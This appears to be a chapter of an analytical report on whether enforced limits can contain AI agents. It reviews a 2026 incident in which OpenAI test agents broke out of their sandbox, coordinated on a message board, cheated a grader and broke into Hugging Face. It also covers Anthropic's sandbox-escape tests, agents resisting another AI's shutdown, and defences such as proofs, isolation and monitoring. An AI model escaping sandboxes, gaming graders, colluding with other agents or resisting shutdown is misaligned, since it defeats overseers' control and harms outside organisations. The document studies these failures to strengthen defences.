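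An agent's dispositions still matter because they affect how often it tests those controls. If one attempt in 10,000 to get round them succeeds, an agent that runs into them by accident ten times a year has about a 0.1% chance of getting through in any one year. An agent that looks for a way round them 100 times a day has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.9999³⁶⁵⁰⁰). This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, so it may understate the risk from a capable agent, which could learn from each failure.

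Training that makes an agent less inclined to interfere therefore protects the controls, even if nobody can prove the training worked. The company can also log every instruction its payment software refuses. A rise from a few a month to dozens a day would be a reason to take the agent offline and investigate before one gets through.

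## What has happened when AI systems met enforced limits?

Most evidence of how AI systems behave at enforced limits comes from tests, including some that went wrong. In the best-documented failure, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

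OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as highly isolated. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet access and could install software packages only through an internal server. OpenAI also intended agents on separate tasks to have no contact with one another.

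None of these limits held, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August. Agents reached the internet in late May, during training runs, and again on 8 July. They also set up a message board for themselves. Between 10 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Perez cites a review in which METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 that joined the attack.

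OpenAI had reduced several safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models refused fewer requests about hacking than the public versions, and the filters that block high-risk cyber activity were off. The tests also ran without OpenAI's usual instructions to stay within bounds or the second model that reviews risky actions in its products. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

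OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates the effect of safeguards that were missing during the incident. Using ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's current monitor, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made both estimates after the incident and had improved the monitor using what it learned from it, so the monitor might do less well on an unfamiliar incident.

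OpenAI's staff also had warnings at the time.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected a test run scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
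| 5 July | After the package server failed, investigators found that agents had gained administrator access to it | Took the server offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the known flaw and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | Asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Began stopping the tests, and connected them to the intrusion on 20 July |

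Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its systems before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The 27 June alert came two weeks before the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers. The responders traced the activity to the right test but judged that it could continue.

Stopping the research model also took longer than stopping the tests, although it was OpenAI's own unreleased model and ran on systems the company controlled. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that all work on that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version.

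Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, so the independent evidence covers only part of this history. The account of the missed warnings and the shutdown therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's own investigation, although the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings.

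The tests themselves seem to have led the agents to push against the limits. There were 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there ((93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700)). Most of the agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating, but they believed that the grader would also check how they got it. The grader did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

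### Limits that were never in place

Some incidents reported as escapes involved no working barrier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests built by an outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the machines online.

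The incidents went unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. It found the fourth in August, though it had happened in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

In its July tests, AISI deliberately allowed internet access, as was standard for its cyber tests at the time. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 also ran without its cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Those runs are evidence of how the model behaves when only its instructions limit it, not of how strong any barrier is.

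### Tests with a deliberate gap

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic built to study what a model does when a barrier is flawed. Siren gives the model a routine task in a sandbox that the researchers deliberately weakened, and places something useful for the task outside. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) adds that the test has more than 1,700 scenarios built from 26 sandboxes, and that the researchers chose flaws that were easy to find. Some tasks are impossible without leaving the sandbox. The prompts may stress urgency, but they never give permission to leave.

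The four newest models looked outside the sandbox, or tried to reach outside it, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. In far fewer scenarios, they used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed, which Anthropic calls misaligned use. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* gives the rates for those models and two older ones. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also published results from more than 1,800 weakened-sandbox scenarios when it released Mythos 5.2. Those results count any use of files or credentials from outside, not only misaligned use, so the two columns measure different things.

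| Model | Used something from outside the sandbox (release tests) | Misaligned use (Siren) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | Between 0.6% and 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | Between 0.6% and 1.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | Between 0.6% and 1.6% |

Researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford tested AI agents assigned to supervise another AI system and switch it off if necessary. The agents tried to prevent its shutdown in 38.3% of cases, according to AOinform, a Russian-language news site citing the German newspaper Bild.

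These percentages do not estimate how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use, as Anthropic says of its own figures. Siren measures how a model behaves when a flaw is within easy reach and the model has a reason to use it. The everyday rate also depends on how often those conditions occur. Suppose, using invented figures, that one sandbox in 100 has such a flaw and one task in 50 gives the agent a reason to leave. A model with a 1.6% rate in the test would then exploit a flaw in about 3 tasks per million (0.016 × 0.01 × 0.02). The share of sandboxes with a flaw within easy reach would rise as models got better at finding flaws.

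Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 also reports a low rate in monitored use: fewer than 0.01% of completions involved a class of unwanted actions aimed at finishing the user's task. A completion is a single output, whereas a Siren scenario is a whole task designed to be tempting, so the ratio of the two rates would be meaningless.

The large fall between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 is hard to interpret. Anthropic attributes some of it to training that discourages crossing boundaries, but says this isn't enough to explain the result for Mythos 5.2. The newer models also suspected a test more often, raising the possibility in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the older two. A model might stay inside because it has learned to respect the boundary or because it thinks somebody is watching, and Anthropic can't tell which. Either way, the test measures a model's inclination to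 stay inside. Because the flaws in the test sandbox were easy to find, the test also can't show how long a well-built sandbox would contain a model.

The easiest remedy Anthropic tried was to add a description of the sandbox and six rules to the model's instructions, which cut attempts to leave by 68% to 96%. With these instructions, the newest models left the sandbox in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, but Mythos 5 still left in nearly a quarter. An operator who relies on such rules needs to test them again with every new model, just as a company would after switching the model behind an agent that controls a spending cap.

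### Does a capable system defeat every limit?

The July incident seems to support the sweeping argument that no enforcement mechanism will hold, because each consists of code, hardware or people, and a capable enough AI system will find flaws in all three.

People who build and test AI systems accept that limits can fail. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), Kaviani expects models to keep finding "zero-day" flaws, which nobody has yet fixed, even as companies strengthen their systems. OpenAI concluded in July that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust.

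Each mechanism may have a flaw, but that doesn't mean none will hold. To get past a limit, a system has to find a flaw it can exploit in every layer in its way before somebody stops it. Defenders can try to prevent this by proving that certain kinds of flaw don't exist, removing routes the system could use, finding flaws before it does, or reacting in time.

### Proving that a flaw doesn't exist

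A test tries a program on some inputs, while a proof can cover every input. In a machine-checked proof, a small program called a proof checker verifies each logical step. A false proof won't pass a correct checker, so people can rely on a proof that passes even if an AI system they don't trust wrote it.

Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. The seL4 proofs cover far more of what the software does, so comparing the two exaggerates the progress. But Anderson's panel wanted a checker small enough to verify completely, and that becomes practical for larger checkers as proofs take less work.

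However, a proof covers only the property that was proved. One of the October results is that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This rules out a common way of breaking into software, but the proof doesn't cover longer inputs or programs that do several things at once. The invoice company's daily cap can fail when two payments arrive together, so the company would have to prove that its payment software enforces the cap for simultaneous requests.

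A proof about the software would not have prevented some of the incidents either. The PocketOS agent deleted a database using a credential that allowed the deletion. Anthropic's test machines were online because someone had misconfigured them, and even a fully verified sandbox could be connected to the wrong network.

### Removing the route

Removing a route avoids the risk of a faulty check, since a check has to give the right answer every time an agent uses the route. After the July incident, OpenAI removed the package server from that research environment and initially blocked all outbound connections. Its new design doesn't allow high-risk work any path to the internet, including indirect paths through other services, and puts two separate layers of network control around that work.

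A second layer helps only if it doesn't fail along with the first. Suppose three layers each fail once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts. If one failure in ten has a shared cause that defeats every layer, such as a stolen administrator credential, they all fail together about once in 1,000 attempts. OpenAI therefore calls for independent controls. It also calls for constant testing, because ordinary changes to a system can accidentally reopen a route past the controls.

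Isolation also gets in the way of useful work. The server was there so that OpenAI's agents could install software. OpenAI accepted slower research in return for tighter controls, and in August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The invoice company can keep its agent off the internet, but the agent still has to pay bills, so at least one route to the bank has to stay open with a check on it.

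### Finding the flaw first

Defenders can also use AI to find flaws, and they can start earlier because they have the source code before release. Anthropic's marketing page *Defense at the pace threats now demand* reports that Mozilla shipped 271 additional fixes in one Firefox release with the help of Claude Mythos Preview, more than 20 times its monthly average.

It isn't clear whether this process is running out of flaws to find. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that each round with a newer Claude model had left fewer and subtler bugs, which suggests that defenders are making progress. He also said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1, which suggests that every earlier scan had missed a good deal.

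Results also depend on the defender's model. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3%. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. A defender with a weaker model than the attacker's will therefore miss some flaws. This is a particular problem when the attacker is a developer's own unreleased model, because no outside defender has an equal one. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a partial solution, in which users receive a patch or a security alert but no direct access to the model.

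Finding a flaw also protects nobody until someone fixes it and the fix reaches the affected machines. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, an opinion piece without figures from the consultancy Forrester, predicts "triage fatigue" among security teams that have to sort through reports of flaws. It notes that the volunteers who maintain much open-source software need help.

The number of known, unfixed flaws is roughly the rate of discovery multiplied by the average time to fix one. If researchers find 2 flaws a month in the software that the invoice company uses, and each takes a month to fix, about 2 are open at any time. If AI raises discovery to 20 a month and fixing takes as long as before, about 20 are open. To get back to 2, the maintainers would have to fix each flaw in about three days. Discovery doesn't create these flaws, but an attacker with a similar model can find them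 too, and publishing a report reveals them to everyone else.

OpenAI blocked one flaw after the 5 July alert, but agents were back on the internet on 8 July through another that nobody had known about. On 19 July, agents used a flaw that was already public but still present on OpenAI's machines.

### Holding for long enough

A sandbox that will eventually fail can still prevent harm if breaking it takes longer than noticing the attempt and stopping it. Similarly, manufacturers rate some safes by how many minutes they resist a burglar with tools, and the rating is useful if the alarm works and the police arrive within that time.

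OpenAI's limits delayed the harm for two weeks after the 27 June alert, and nobody used that time. The agents regained internet access on 8 July and reached Hugging Face's servers three days later. OpenAI's decisive alert came eleven days after they regained access.

OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity when a severe alert arrives, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This makes the human part of the system fail closed, and it might well have stopped the run on 27 June. If the monitor really would give a day's warning, 30 minutes is quick enough. OpenAI eventually wants to shut down severe cases automatically.

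The approach depends on somebody noticing, though, and Anthropic took seven months to find the January incident. It also does little against harm that is quick and permanent, such as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, so actions like that have to be checked before they are carried out.

### "Provable safety" against an unlimited adversary

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) assumes an AI system that deliberately seeks a catastrophe, has unlimited intelligence, and knows the full design and source code of whatever constrains it. The paper claims to have formally proved that its framework would still enforce its rules on such a system.

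The AI system can act only by sending commands to a rule enforcement module, a deterministic program that checks each command against rules written by people. The module passes on commands that comply and replaces the others with a safe alternative, which may be to do nothing. In a self-driving car, the module would run on a separate controller wired to the brakes, steering and sensors. The controller runs only software with a valid digital signature. Two terminals outside the car sign the rules and the module, and both stay offline and switched off except when signing.

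This resembles Anderson's reference monitor, with cryptography protecting the monitor from tampering. If an AI system can affect a car only through a correct checker, it can't break a rule that the checker enforces, however intelligent it is. The claim therefore depends on the checker being correct and on the system having no other way to affect the car.

Wang and colleagues first assume that the AI system and the system it controls run on physically separate devices. This is realistic for a car or a power station, and the invoice company could put its payment software on a separate machine. Separating them is much harder for an AI developer whose agents work on the same clusters that run the controls, as OpenAI's did in July.

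They also assume that the AI system attacks only through software and networks, which includes software attacks on hardware but excludes physical attacks. But people helping an AI system could carry out physical attacks, and researchers have extracted keys from a server's processor with equipment costing under $1,000. Read literally, the assumption also leaves out an AI system persuading an official to sign a looser rule, which an adversary with unlimited intelligence would presumably be good at.

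Wang and colleagues argue that even unlimited intelligence could break a cryptographic system only by trying every key. They calculate that this would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years for a 256-bit key, even with a powerful processor for every person on Earth. This is right for an ideal cipher, but they also cite factoring as a basis for security, and the best known attack on RSA is far faster than trying every key. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. A security proof typically shows that breaking a scheme would require solving a problem that people believe is hard, and an intelligent system might find an easier solution, as Claude did in its attack on HAWK. The keys must also stay secret. The offline terminals make this more likely but can't ensure it if the people who hold the keys are careless or dishonest.

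The module has to be correct. A signature confirms who approved a program but doesn't show that it is free of bugs, and a deterministic program can make the same mistake every time. The module also translates rules from near-ordinary language into formal ones, and it would enforce a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one. Its safe alternatives have to suit the situation, because doing nothing is harmless for a payment but will crash a car at speed.

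The most important assumption is that people can write rules which, if fully enforced, prevent catastrophic harm from foreseeable risks. An adversary with unlimited intelligence would look for harms that the rule-writers had not foreseen, including harms from a series of permitted commands. Wang and colleagues reply that people can update the rules, so the rules need to cover only current and near-future risks. Updating the rules would work for forty payments of £490, which the invoice company could discover in its accounts and forbid the next day, but not if the first unforeseen harm were catastrophic.
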